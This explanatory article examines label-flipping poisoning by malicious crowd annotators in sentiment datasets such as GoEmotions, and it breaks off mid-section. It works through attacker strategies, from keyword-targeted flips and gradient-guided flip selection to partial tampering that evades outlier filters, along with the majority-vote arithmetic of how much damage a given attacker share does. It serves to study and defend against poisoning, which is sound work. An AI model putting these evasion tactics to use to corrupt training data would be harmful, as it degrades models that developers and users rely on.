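# Label flipping by malicious annotators in crowd-labelled sentiment data, and how the damage depends on their share

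## How sentiment labels are collected from a crowd, and where false ones enter

Sentiment analysis automatically sorts texts by the attitude or emotion they express. Developers use it to analyse customer feedback, build chatbots and find harmful behaviour online. They usually build a sentiment classifier by gathering texts, asking people to label each one, and training a model to reproduce the labels. They often know little about the labellers. Ferdinan and Kocoń (2023), in *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, list crowd workers, volunteers and ordinary users of social networks among the usual sources of labels.

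An annotator is a person or account that labels texts. A genuine annotator reports their own reading of a text, whether or not others agree with it. A malicious annotator, or attacker, tries to change or degrade the model by submitting labels they do not believe. The basic method is label flipping, in which the attacker replaces the label they would honestly give with another and leaves the text unchanged. The damage depends on what share of the annotators are attackers, how often each attacker falsifies a label, and what the developers do with the labels.

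### The GoEmotions dataset

The central experiment on this question, by Ferdinan and Kocoń, uses *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a collection of English Reddit comments released by a team at Google Research. The team asked annotators to mark each comment with one or more of 27 emotions, or as neutral. Ferdinan and Kocoń count 58,011 comments (Demszky and colleagues give 58,009) and 211,225 annotations from 82 annotators, with up to five annotators per comment. An annotation here is everything one annotator selected for one comment.

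That comes to about 3.6 annotations per text and 2,600 per annotator, but the annotators' workloads were very unequal. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reports a mean of 2,371 annotations per annotator, with a standard deviation of 2,180, in the version of the dataset that Demszky and colleagues prepared for training. In the training portion, 29 annotators had fewer than 1,000 annotations each, and six of those had fewer than 100. A tenth of the annotators can therefore supply much more or much less than a tenth of the labels.

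The 28 categories fall into four sentiment groups:

| Sentiment | Categories |
|---|---|
| Positive | admiration, amusement, approval, caring, desire, excitement, gratitude, joy, love, optimism, pride, relief |
| Negative | anger, annoyance, disappointment, disapproval, disgust, embarrassment, fear, grief, nervousness, remorse, sadness |
| Ambiguous | confusion, curiosity, realization, surprise |
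| Neutral | neutral |

"Ambiguous" describes emotions that can be pleasant or unpleasant, such as surprise. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) states that the term does not mean the annotators were unsure. The paper also reports that, among training comments with exactly one final label, 12,823 are neutral and only 39 express grief, which leaves a model very little to learn grief from. Ferdinan and Kocoń predict the four groups instead of the 28 categories because of this imbalance.

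### One comment, from Reddit to the training set

One comment in the dataset reads: "This caught me off guard for real. I'm actually off my bed laughing". Its final labels are surprise and amusement.

To choose comments for labelling, Demszky and colleagues began with Reddit comments from 2005 to January 2019 and kept only subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) with at least 10,000 comments. They removed offensive material and kept comments of 3 to 30 tokens, counting punctuation. They also wanted a balanced mix of sentiments, but the comments had no labels yet, so they trained a pilot model on about 2,200 labelled examples and used its predictions. They dropped any subreddit where the model put more than 30% of comments in the neutral group, or less than 20% in any of the other three, and they capped the number of comments per predicted emotion. After further balancing, 315,000 comments from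 482 subreddits remained, and the team sampled from these at random.

An annotator can first affect the model through the pilot labels, because they influence which texts it learns from. In GoEmotions, the research team reviewed the pilot examples itself. A project that took its pilot labels from an open crowd would not have this protection.

Next, three annotators received the comment. They saw only its text, without the author or subreddit, beside a table of the emotions. They were told to identify the emotions the writer expressed and to select only those they were reasonably confident about. If they were not certain of any emotion, they could choose Neutral. They could also tick a box to mark the comment as especially hard to label, and then leave the emotions blank.

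Most of an attacker's opportunity lies here, because annotators control everything they report about a comment, though they cannot edit the comment itself. An attacker can select a false emotion, add a false one to a true one, label an emotional comment Neutral, or tick the box and give no label. Withholding a label would be hard to notice, since annotators differ widely in how often they use the box. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, found 3,411 such responses among the 211,225 annotations. Among annotators with at least 100 annotations, the rate ranged from zero to about 12.6%.

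Demszky and colleagues print only the final labels for the laughing comment, so this example uses invented individual votes. The first annotator chooses amusement, the second chooses amusement and surprise, and the third chooses surprise and joy.

If no two of the three annotators chose the same emotion, the team had two more annotators label the comment. If every comment had either three or five annotators, the average of 3.6 implies that about 30% needed the extra pair. A false label can trigger this extra round when an honest one would have matched another annotator's. The developers then pay for two more annotators, even if the false label never reaches the model.

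Before training, Demszky and colleagues removed every emotion label that only one annotator had chosen for a comment, then removed the comments that had no labels left. This kept 93% of the comments. For example, if only one annotator chooses joy for a comment, but at least two choose amusement and at least two choose surprise, the comment loses the joy label and keeps the other two.

If the third annotator is malicious and submits anger, amusement still has two votes, but surprise and anger have one each, so the comment enters training labelled only as amusement. The attacker has failed to add a false label but has removed a true one. If the second annotator also attacks and submits anger, anger has two votes and amusement one, so the comment about laughing enters training labelled as anger.

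Finally, the team randomly split the comments into 80% for training the model, 10% for tuning it and 10% for testing it. The same pool of annotators had labelled all three parts. False labels in the test part don't change the model but distort its measured quality, so Ferdinan and Kocoń score their models only on genuine annotators' labels.

### Poisoning, evasion and label flipping

Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines as an attack during training in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. For example, someone could poison a hate-speech filter during its development by labelling hundreds of hateful comments as harmless. Evasion attacks happen after training, when an attacker alters the input so that the model misclassifies it, for example by misspelling the insults in a comment to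 get it past the finished filter.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates poisoning attacks that change only the labels, only the inputs (here, the texts), or both. An attacker who can post on Reddit but has no part in the labelling might plant comments containing an odd word and let genuine annotators label them correctly, which is called clean-label poisoning. Annotators in a project like GoEmotions, by contrast, control the labels but not the texts.

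The number of false labels an attacker needs depends on the goal. NIST notes that degrading a whole model through label flipping may require a large percentage of falsified examples. Several falsified examples can be enough to change the model's answer on a few chosen inputs.

### One label per text, or every label

One way developers can use three or five annotations per comment is to aggregate them into a single label before training. According to Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, the most common method is majority vote, which gives the comment the label that most of its annotators chose. The GoEmotions filter is less strict and keeps an emotion if at least two of five annotators chose it. Other methods estimate how reliable each annotator is and weight the votes accordingly.

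The alternative is to train on every annotation separately. The laughing comment then appears in the training data three times, each time with one annotator's labels. Ferdinan and Kocoń train their baseline model this way. Its only input is the text, so it gives the same prediction for every reader.

The two approaches respond differently to a false label. Suppose three annotators decide whether a comment is negative, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and all three honest answers are 0. One attacker changes the votes to 1, 0, 0. Majority vote still returns 0, but a model trained on all three votes to minimise squared error is pulled towards their average, which has moved from 0 to 1/3. Majority vote hides the attack until the attackers outnumber the others on a text. With two attackers, the majority label becomes 1, while the average reaches only 2/3.

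Keeping the annotations separate also makes a personalised model possible, which takes the annotator's identity along with the text and predicts how that person would label it. This requires data that record who labelled what, as the raw GoEmotions files do. According to Hugging Face's *GoEmotions* page, each row holds one annotator's judgement of one comment, with that annotator's ID.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested whether keeping each annotator's labels separate lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. They gave one shared language model a separate output for each annotator, then took the majority of the predicted labels. On 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had checked for hate speech, this scored 59.5 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs to 100. A model trained on majority labels scored 57.3. On six emotions from GoEmotions, the scores of the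 two approaches largely overlapped. The researchers attributed this weaker result partly to annotators who had labelled too few comments to train their outputs. They kept labels separate to preserve honest disagreement, which is common in sentiment data, rather than for security.

### Why honest annotators disagree

In some labelling tasks it is fair to assume one right answer. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give recognising objects and reading handwritten digits as examples, and contrast them with sentiment analysis, where several readings of the same text can be defensible. They write the label that annotator *i* believes to be correct for text *j* as

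μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is the reading that annotators share and δᵢⱼ is the stable difference in how this annotator interprets this text. Mistakes come on top of that, from difficult texts, careless annotators or a tired afternoon. In digit reading δ is close to zero and nearly all disagreement is error. In sentiment it can be large even when everybody is careful and sincere.

Annotators often disagree about the labels in GoEmotions. At least two agree on some label for 94% of the texts, but three or more agree for only 31%. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a Cohen's kappa of 27% for the dataset, which is low. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 100% as perfect agreement.

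Some of this disagreement comes from annotators' habits. Öhman and colleagues compared each annotator with others who had judged the same comments. Of the 76 annotators they could compare, half selected between 0.12 fewer and 0.10 more labels per comment than the others did, but one selected almost two more. Annotators also differed in how they distinguished similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, even after the researchers allowed for how many labels each person tended to use.

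An annotator who often disagrees with the others may therefore be sincere, which complicates defences against label flipping. Majority voting discards honest minority readings along with false labels. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, criticises majority voting for silencing minority perspectives on subjective tasks.

### Measuring the fit with R²

Ferdinan and Kocoń score their models with R², the share of variation in the true labels that the predictions account for:

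R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the labels and their mean)

Each of the four items in this example is one genuine annotator's answer to whether a comment is negative. The answers are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so their mean is 0.5 and the squared differences from it add up to 1. The predictions below are invented.

| Item | True label | Always the mean | Clean model | Poisoned model |
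|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.18 |
| R² | | 0 | 0.60 | −0.18 |

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. The poisoned model has learned to call nearly everything negative. It does well on items 1 and 4, but its errors on items 2 and 3 are so large that its R² falls below 0.

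Honest disagreement also limits the score. Suppose items 3 and 4 are the same comment, which one annotator found negative and another did not. A baseline model must give both items the same number. Its best prediction is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 on each, so its R² cannot exceed 0.5 even if it gets the other two items exactly right. A personalised model can predict 0.4 for one annotator and 0.6 for the other, as the clean model in the table does. A modest R² on sentiment data is therefore not in itself a sign of attack, and the damage has to be measured by comparing the score with the same model's score on clean labels.

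## What makes a label malicious, and the forms a flip can take

Ferdinan and Kocoń point out that sincere dissenters and attackers can both look like statistical outliers. They therefore define a malicious annotator by motive, and their definition rests on three premises.

One premise is that a malicious annotator does not label from personal values or moral justification. This makes more sense if it means that a malicious label does not express what the annotator thinks of the text, whatever their reason for lying. Read literally, the premise would exclude people who falsify labels for a cause, such as someone who feels morally justified in marking slurs as harmless because they regard hate-speech filters as censorship. But Ferdinan and Kocoń list politically motivated false reporting among the attacks that concern them.

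The annotator must also aim to introduce unwanted behaviour into the model, or at least to degrade it. This condition excludes careless annotators, but it isn't enough on its own, because honest annotators can also want to change a model. For example, someone might join a labelling project so that a filter will catch insults against their own group, yet label every text as they see it.

Hired attackers are harder to classify as malicious, because they may want only the fee, while whoever pays them wants to do damage. But an annotator who knowingly submits false labels for money adopts that aim for the length of the job. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015), in *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, recruited workers through one crowdsourcing task to attack another, and about a third were willing.

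Finally, the annotator can act only through labels. Ferdinan and Kocoń's attackers know that their labels will train a model, but they neither know nor care about its architecture. They have no access to the training environment and no advanced technical skill. This assumption limits the attacker's power but has little to do with malice, since someone who broke into the training server would be just as malicious.

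### Definitions based on behaviour

In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) define adversaries without reference to motive. They assume that honest workers follow some statistical model and call anyone who departs from it an adversary. The simplest is the "one-coin" model, in which each worker has a fixed probability of answering correctly. Under this model, a worker who lazily answers "yes" to everything is an adversary. For subjective questions, they take the majority opinion as the true label, so a persistent minority view counts as error.

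When questions have right answers, developers lose little by ignoring annotators' motives. They see only the labels, and a model trained on the same labels learns the same thing whatever the annotators intended. Ignoring motive can also work in practice. When Jagabathula and colleagues removed up to ten outlying workers from each of five real datasets, standard aggregation methods became 9.8% more accurate on average.

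Researchers who define malice by motive often still measure it by behaviour. In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) define malicious workers as people with ulterior motives that depart from the instructions. But they score maliciousness as the fraction of a worker's answers that are unacceptable, and they acknowledge that a response alone cannot show what the worker intended.

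Motive still matters, because it affects what developers should do. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that developers can usually fix mistakes or improve the task to resolve disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, whereas disagreement rooted in personal beliefs is worth recording. Neither response suits attackers, because unlike sincere dissenters, they have a plan that they can adapt. For example, if a platform removes everyone who disagrees with the majority on more than 30% of texts, an attacker can falsify only 25%.

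### Four annotators

Suppose 100 texts mention the government, and most annotators find 40 of them negative and 60 not. The table compares four invented annotators who label all 100.

| Annotator | Behaviour | Labels matching the majority | Malicious under Ferdinan and Kocoń's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere critic | Finds every text negative | 40 | No |
| Random clicker | Picks "negative" or "not negative" by chance | About 50 | No |
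| Partisan | Finds every text negative, like the rest of an organised group | 40 | No |
| Half-time saboteur | Reads texts as the majority does, but falsifies half of the labels that should be "not negative" | About 70 | Yes |

The saboteur, the only attacker in the table, submits about 30 false labels and still agrees with the majority more than any other annotator does. A rule that removed the annotators who disagreed most with the majority first would remove the saboteur last.

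The critic's labels are ordinary subjective data. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) notes that annotators' beliefs and identities can shape what they find offensive. A developer may reasonably limit one unusual reader's influence on a general-purpose model, but that is a decision about whom the model should represent.

The clicker wants to be paid quickly and isn't trying to influence the model, so he fits Gadiraju and colleagues' definition, which counts quick payment as an ulterior motive, but not Ferdinan and Kocoń's. Gadiraju and colleagues gave 1,000 crowd workers a survey with two simple attention checks, and 432 failed at least one. Nearly 60% of those were "fast deceivers", who, for example, typed gibberish or pasted one answer into several boxes. Others had followed the instructions and given valid answers elsewhere, and had apparently just missed the check. All of these workers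 can damage a dataset, but most of them may not have cared what it would be used to train.

The partisans label sincerely, even though they coordinate. Their coordination affects who labels the texts, so the developer gets an unrepresentative sample of opinions. They may still count as adversaries under a behavioural definition, because the one-coin model assumes that workers make mistakes independently, and *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* treats workers whose errors are correlated as departing from that model.

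A group member who follows the group's position on a text they privately consider harmless is hard to classify. That label is a flip, even if all their others are sincere, so it is often clearer to ask whether a label is malicious than whether a person is. The same applies to the saboteur, since about 70 of their labels are honest and useful. Ferdinan and Kocoń simulate such people with a "compromise probability", the chance that an attacker tampers with a given annotation.

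### Two crowds with identical labels

Two crowds of ten annotators might label the same texts about the government. In crowd A, three people sincerely find the texts negative, while in crowd B, three attackers find them inoffensive but label them negative.

| Annotators | Submitted label | Honest reading in crowd A | Honest reading in crowd B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Not negative | Not negative | Not negative |
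| 8–10 | Negative | Negative | Not negative |

Any method that uses only the submitted labels receives the same input from both crowds, so it must give the same output. Flagging annotators 8 to 10 is a mistake in crowd A, where they are sincere, and not flagging them is a mistake in crowd B, where they are attackers. Randomizing the decision doesn't help, because a method that flags them with probability *f* is right about crowd B with probability *f* and about crowd A with probability 1 − *f*, which averages to one half.

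Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of evidence. Write *L* for the table of labels:

P(attack | L) = P(L | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(L | attack) × P(attack) + P(L | dissent) × P(dissent)]

If attackers copy sincere dissenters perfectly, both explanations make *L* equally likely and the formula reduces to P(attack). A developer who thought there was a 5% chance of an attack before seeing the labels should still think so afterwards. Adding more texts or annotators does not change this as long as the imitation holds. In Chew and colleagues' notation, a large personal difference δ and a deliberate lie can produce the same label.

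Methods that identify attackers from labels rely on an extra assumption, usually that most annotators are honest and that the task has right answers. With these assumptions, *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* can estimate each worker's error rate even if almost half of the workers collude. Most annotators are honest in both of the crowds above, so the result depends on assuming that the three dissenters are wrong, which is false in crowd A. *Beyond Majority Voting* makes the opposite assumption by treating each group of annotators who agree with each other as a perspective, so it could mistake the attackers in crowd B for a legitimate minority.

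Jagabathula and colleagues prove that, even when honest workers never make mistakes, *k* attackers who choose their answers carefully can make their labels indistinguishable from those of *k* honest workers. A guess about which group is honest is then right only half the time. Attackers can do even better when they outnumber honest workers on each text. One of the paper's scoring methods penalises a worker on each disputed text by 1 divided by the number of workers who gave the same answer. If three honest workers give one label and four attackers give the other on every text, each honest worker receives a penalty of 1/3 and each attacker only 1/4, so the method removes the honest workers first.

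Real attackers may be worse at imitating sincere critics. They might mark "The government finally fixed our road, thank you!" as negative, which even a committed critic of the government would probably not do. If attackers are 20 times as likely as sincere critics to produce the observed labels, a 5% suspicion that an annotator is an attacker rises to about 51%. But to estimate that ratio, the developer must know what the text means and how sincere critics read such texts, and the table of labels doesn't include either.

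Annotators' explanations for their labels could also help. *NUTMEG* (2025) mentions a 2024 method that evaluates such explanations to separate errors from valid disagreement. The method was built for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attackers can invent explanations, but writing convincing ones for thousands of texts takes more work than clicking a label.

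*NUTMEG* models subpopulations of annotators because disagreement in tasks such as judging offensiveness correlates with gender, race, age and region. Crowd A's dissent could be more believable if the three dissenters share a background in which that view is common. But background information could also mislead if attackers all claim the same background or happen to share one. Stronger evidence would come from outside the labelling task, such as messages recruiting people to submit false labels, or payment records linking accounts presented as separate people.

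### Five kinds of flip

A transition table describes how an annotator turns readings into labels. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the annotator submits label *j* when the true label is *i*, so every row adds up to 1. Hagerer, Szabo and colleagues use one table for each annotator or group in *End-to-End Annotator Bias Approximation on Crowdsourced Single-Label Sentiment Analysis*.

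Sentiment often has no single true label, so each row in the tables below stands for the annotator's own honest reading unless stated otherwise. A genuine annotator who makes no mistakes has a 1 in every cell where the label they give matches their reading, however unusual that reading is. The tables show what attackers do when they tamper. Someone who tampers half the time has a table that is the average of the one shown and a genuine annotator's.

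An attacker can reverse their own reading of a text, labelling positive as negative and negative as positive. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the example of changing a review's sentiment from positive to negative.

| Honest reading | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 | 1 | 0 |
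| Negative | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With two labels coded 0 and 1, reversal turns *y* into 1 − *y*. With more labels there is no single opposite, so simulations need a rule. Zhao and colleagues define the flip as a random choice among the other labels, so with three labels each of the two wrong ones would have probability 1/2. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) instead moves every label one place along a fixed list and sends the last back to the start, so positive would become neutral, neutral negative, and negative positive. If a dataset has as many positive texts as negative ones, swapping the two leaves the totals about the same, and a developer who checks only the totals will see nothing odd.

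One form of flipping is to submit the same label for every text, whatever the attacker thinks of it. Ferdinan and Kocoń's simulated attackers always set Negative to 1 and the other three sentiment groups to 0.

| Honest reading | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is identical to a genuine annotator's, so the number of false labels depends on how many texts the attacker truly judges to be negative. In a set of angry complaints, few of the attacker's labels would be false. Jagabathula and colleagues show that removing everyone who only ever gives one label is a poor defence. If nearly all the texts deserve that label, many honest annotators will also give only that one. A smart adversary can also pick the most common label and appear accurate without reading the texts.

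An attacker can **oppose the expected consensus** by guessing what most people will answer and submitting something else. The rows stand for the guessed consensus. If the attacker expects a neutral majority, they pick positive or negative at random.

| Expected consensus | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Negative | 1 | 0 | 0 |

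Opposing the consensus looks like reversal, and the two differ only on neutral texts if the attacker always reads texts as the majority does. If the attacker has unusual opinions, they can differ completely. An attacker who dislikes a text that everyone else enjoys will oppose the consensus by labelling it honestly, so the label is not a flip even though the motive is bad. Opposing the consensus is easier on public rating sites, where attackers can see other people's ratings first. It also produces a lot of disagreement, which an outlier filter can easily detect.

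**Random labels.** The attacker ignores the text and picks any label with equal probability.

| Honest reading | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Neutral | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Negative | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A third of these random labels match the honest reading by chance, so only two thirds are false. Hagerer and colleagues call annotators who label at random spammers, and nothing in the table distinguishes a bored spammer from an attacker trying to add noise. They simulated this behaviour on TripAdvisor hotel reviews sorted into positive and negative. In the original data, male reviewers' ratings matched the sentiment predicted from the text about 89% of the time. After the researchers made 80% of the men's ratings random, the match fell to about 60%. That is close to the 58% expected if the unchanged ratings still matched 89% of the time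 and the random ones matched half the time (0.2 × 0.89 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58).

**Flipping only keyword texts.** The attacker labels honestly unless a text contains a chosen word, as in Ferdinan and Kocoń's experiments. Strictly, this attacker has two tables: the fixed-label table for texts with the keyword, and the genuine annotator's table for the rest. If 10% of texts at each sentiment contain the keyword, the average over all texts is:

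| Honest reading | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Negative | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This person appears to be a reliable annotator with a slight negative leaning. The hotel reviewers had a mismatch of about 11% without any attack, so a developer who looked only at averages could easily miss a keyword attack of this size. Separate tables for texts with and without the word would expose the pattern, but only if the developer suspected the right word. Similar attacks can use other conditions and target labels other than sentiment. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* points out that when people compare a chatbot's answers to help train it, a malicious annotator could reverse their preferences on particular prompts only.

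### Choosing which labels to flip

A transition table records how often an attacker changes each reading, but not which texts they choose, and that choice can matter a lot. Suppose ten texts are ranked from 1 to 10 by how positive their wording is, and texts 6 to 10 are truly positive. An attacker may change two positive labels to negative.

The next table shows what two simple models learn. One picks the cutoff that makes the fewest mistakes on the training labels. The other codes the labels as +1 and −1, fits a straight line by least squares, and puts its cutoff where the line crosses zero.

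| Texts flipped | Fewest-mistakes cutoff | Texts it gets wrong | Least-squares cutoff | Texts it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | 7.5 | 2 | 7.1 | 2 |
| 9 and 10 | 5.5 | 0 | 9.2 | 4 |

Both attacks have the same transition table and the same number of flips. Flipping texts 9 and 10 doesn't change the fewest-mistakes model, which just counts them as errors, but it ruins the least-squares model, which shifts a lot to fit extreme examples. The best labels to flip depend on how the model learns, so someone flipping at random will often waste flips.

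Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, automated the search for damaging flips. Their algorithm tries flipping each remaining training label, retraining the classifier each time, and keeps the flip that causes the largest loss on separate validation data. It repeats this until it reaches the permitted number of flips. With 100 training examples and 20% of the labels flipped, the average classification error rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast cancer records, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam. The attacker in these tests knew the training data, the features and the learning method, an assumption the researchers describe as unrealistic but useful for finding the worst case. They did not report results for random flips for comparison, so we cannot tell how much of the damage came from the choice of which labels to flip.

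El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, made that comparison on two sets of images. During training, a model repeatedly adjusts itself in a direction given by its gradient, which depends on the labels. Their attacker flips the labels that turn this gradient furthest from the honest one. For a simple linear classifier, the gain from changing an example's label from *y* to *c* is

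Γ = (Δ_c − Δ_y) · x

where *x* holds the example's features, and Δ_c and Δ_y are the parts of the honest gradient that belong to the two labels. The attacker calculates Γ for every example within reach and flips those with the highest positive values. With the same number of flips, this generally reduced accuracy more than random flipping did, and the researchers report substantial damage with only 5% of labels changed.

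They also found that, for a fixed number of flips, an attacker usually did more harm with access to more examples, because there were more damaging ones to choose from. This suggests that, in a crowd, many attackers who each falsify a few well-chosen labels could do more harm than a few who falsify everything. But the attacker in this study sees the model throughout training and can choose new flips in every round, whereas an ordinary annotator submits each label once, usually before training begins.

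Results from a sentiment experiment are less alarming. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) used 50,000 film reviews and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. They trained it on clean labels, identified the most influential training reviews, and flipped the labels of those reviews. Its final accuracy fell from 91.1% to 90.3% with 10% of labels flipped, 86.1% with 25%, and 77.2% with 40%. Even these targeted flips did little harm at 10%, perhaps because many other reviews contained the same information, or because this way of ranking reviews does not find the worst possible flips.

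Researchers also disagree about where the damaging examples lie. Paudice and colleagues expect strong attacks to target examples far from the boundary between the classes, where a wrong label is most extreme. Bal and colleagues argue that, for the support vector machines they study, such labels are easy to recognise and attacks on the examples that define the boundary work better. The ten-text example suggests that both can be right for different models.

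Ferdinan and Kocoń's attackers cannot make any of these calculations, because they know nothing about the model. They choose texts more crudely, by keyword. Because they flip only the labels of texts that share a word, and always towards the same label, they can teach the model a false association with that word instead of adding noise across the whole dataset.

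## How attacker share and tampering probability combine

If each attacker tampers rarely, half the annotators in a crowd can be attackers while only a few of its labels are false. Models learn from labels, so the damage depends on how many labels the attackers tamper with. A simple calculation links this number to the size of the attack. It assumes that annotators do equal work on randomly assigned texts, that attackers decide independently when to tamper, and that a model learns the average of its training labels exactly. Its results are predictions, and they change when an assumption fails.

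### From attackers to tampered labels

Let *m* be the fraction of annotators who are attackers, and *p* the chance that an attacker tampers with a label on a text they target. Pick one label at random from the targeted texts. With probability *m* it came from an attacker, who then tampered with it with probability *p*. The tampered label rate is therefore

q = m × p

If 30% of annotators are attackers and each tampers with half of their labels on these texts, *q* is 15%. A tampered label can still happen to be correct.

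When workloads differ, the attackers' share of the labels matters, not their share of the people. If annotator *i* gives *nᵢ* labels on the targeted texts and tampers with probability *pᵢ* (zero for genuine annotators), then

q = Σ nᵢpᵢ ÷ Σ nᵢ

Suppose eight genuine annotators label 100 texts each and two attackers label 400 each. The attackers are 20% of the crowd but supply half of its labels. If they tamper with half of those labels, *q* is 25%, rather than the 10% you would get from their share of the crowd.

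Chance alone can produce a smaller gap of this kind. Eight attackers picked at random from the 82 GoEmotions annotators would supply 9.8% of the labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points because workloads were so unequal. Ferdinan and Kocoń picked eight attackers at random for the 10% setting of their second experiment, so those attackers could easily have supplied 7% or 13% of the labels. With 41 attackers, the average is 50% and the standard deviation is about 5 points, so the relative error is smaller.

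Attackers may also target only some of the texts. If they target a fraction *k*, and those texts receive as many labels as the others, the tampered share of the whole dataset is *q* × *k*. In datasets like GoEmotions, where disagreement brings in extra annotators, an attack could give the targeted texts more labels. In that case, *k* should be the fraction of all labels that are on those texts.

Ferdinan and Kocoń's two experiments vary different parts of the formula:

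| | Attacker share *m* | Tampering probability *p* | Targeted texts *k* | Highest *q* | Highest *q* × *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 50% | 0 to 50% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Experiment 2 | 0 to 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

At their most severe, both attacks affect about a quarter of the dataset, but the attack in experiment 2 is twice as heavy on texts with a keyword.

### Half the crowd half the time, or a quarter of it always

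If 50% of annotators attack and tamper half the time, *q*, the probability that a label is tampered with, is 25%. It is also 25% if a quarter of them attack and always tamper. In a large crowd, the number of tampered labels on any one text follows the same distribution in both cases, so the expected damage is the same for a majority vote or a model that isn't given annotator identities.

The two attacks look different to a developer who can group the labels by annotator. Suppose genuine annotators agree that 100 keyword texts are not negative, and attackers tamper by labelling them "negative". Attackers who always tamper disagree with the consensus on all 100 texts, while those who tamper half the time disagree on about 50. If the developer removes everyone who disagrees on more than 60, *q* falls to zero in the crowd whose attackers always tamper but stays at 25% in the crowd whose attackers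 tamper half the time. Avoiding removal this way takes twice as many people or accounts.

A personalised model also benefits when the tampering is concentrated in a few people, because it can use an annotator's identity to predict false labels. This works perfectly for an attacker who always tampers, but if an attacker tampers only half the time, their identity doesn't indicate which labels are false.

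### Majority voting when genuine annotators agree

Suppose every genuine annotator would give a text the same label, the attackers push the opposite one, and five people vote. The majority is wrong if three, four or five of the labels are tampered ones:

P(wrong) = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

The table also gives the results for three and fifteen votes.

| Tampered label rate *q* | Wrong with 3 votes | Wrong with 5 votes | Wrong with 15 votes |
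|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | Under 0.01% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With five votes, doubling *q* from 10% to 20% multiplies the errors by almost seven. At these levels, a successful attack usually requires three tampered labels on the same text, which becomes much more common as *q* rises. Extra votes greatly reduce errors when *q* is low, but they make no difference at 50% and increase errors above that, because the attackers are then the majority.

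*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives a general upper limit for the chance of a wrong majority among *n* votes, which in the notation used here is

2 × exp(−n(1 − 2q)² ÷ 2)

This limit is very loose for small groups. With five votes and *q* at 10%, it is 40%, while the true figure is 0.9%. It is more useful for showing how many votes a developer needs to withstand a larger attack. To keep the limit constant, *n* must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2q)², so a developer facing 40% tampering needs 16 times as many votes per text as one facing 10%.

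*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve annotators, two of them adversarial and the others of varying skill. Increasing the votes per item from three to seven improved majority voting more than replacing the two adversaries with mediocre annotators did. With the adversaries present, majority voting recovered the right label for 81.2% of items with three votes each, 87.3% with five and 91.0% with seven. Replacing them raised the three-vote result to 85.4%.

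All these figures assume that the attackers act independently. Suppose half of the annotators are attackers, and they agree in advance to tamper with the same half of the keyword texts. The average *q* is still 25%, but it is 50% on the chosen texts and zero on the rest. With five votes per text, the majority is wrong on 25% of the keyword texts, compared with 10.4% if the same attackers had each chosen their texts independently.

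### When genuine annotators disagree

Genuine annotators often disagree about sentiment, which can help attackers. Suppose there are only two labels, and let *e* be the chance that a genuine annotator labels a text differently from the consensus.

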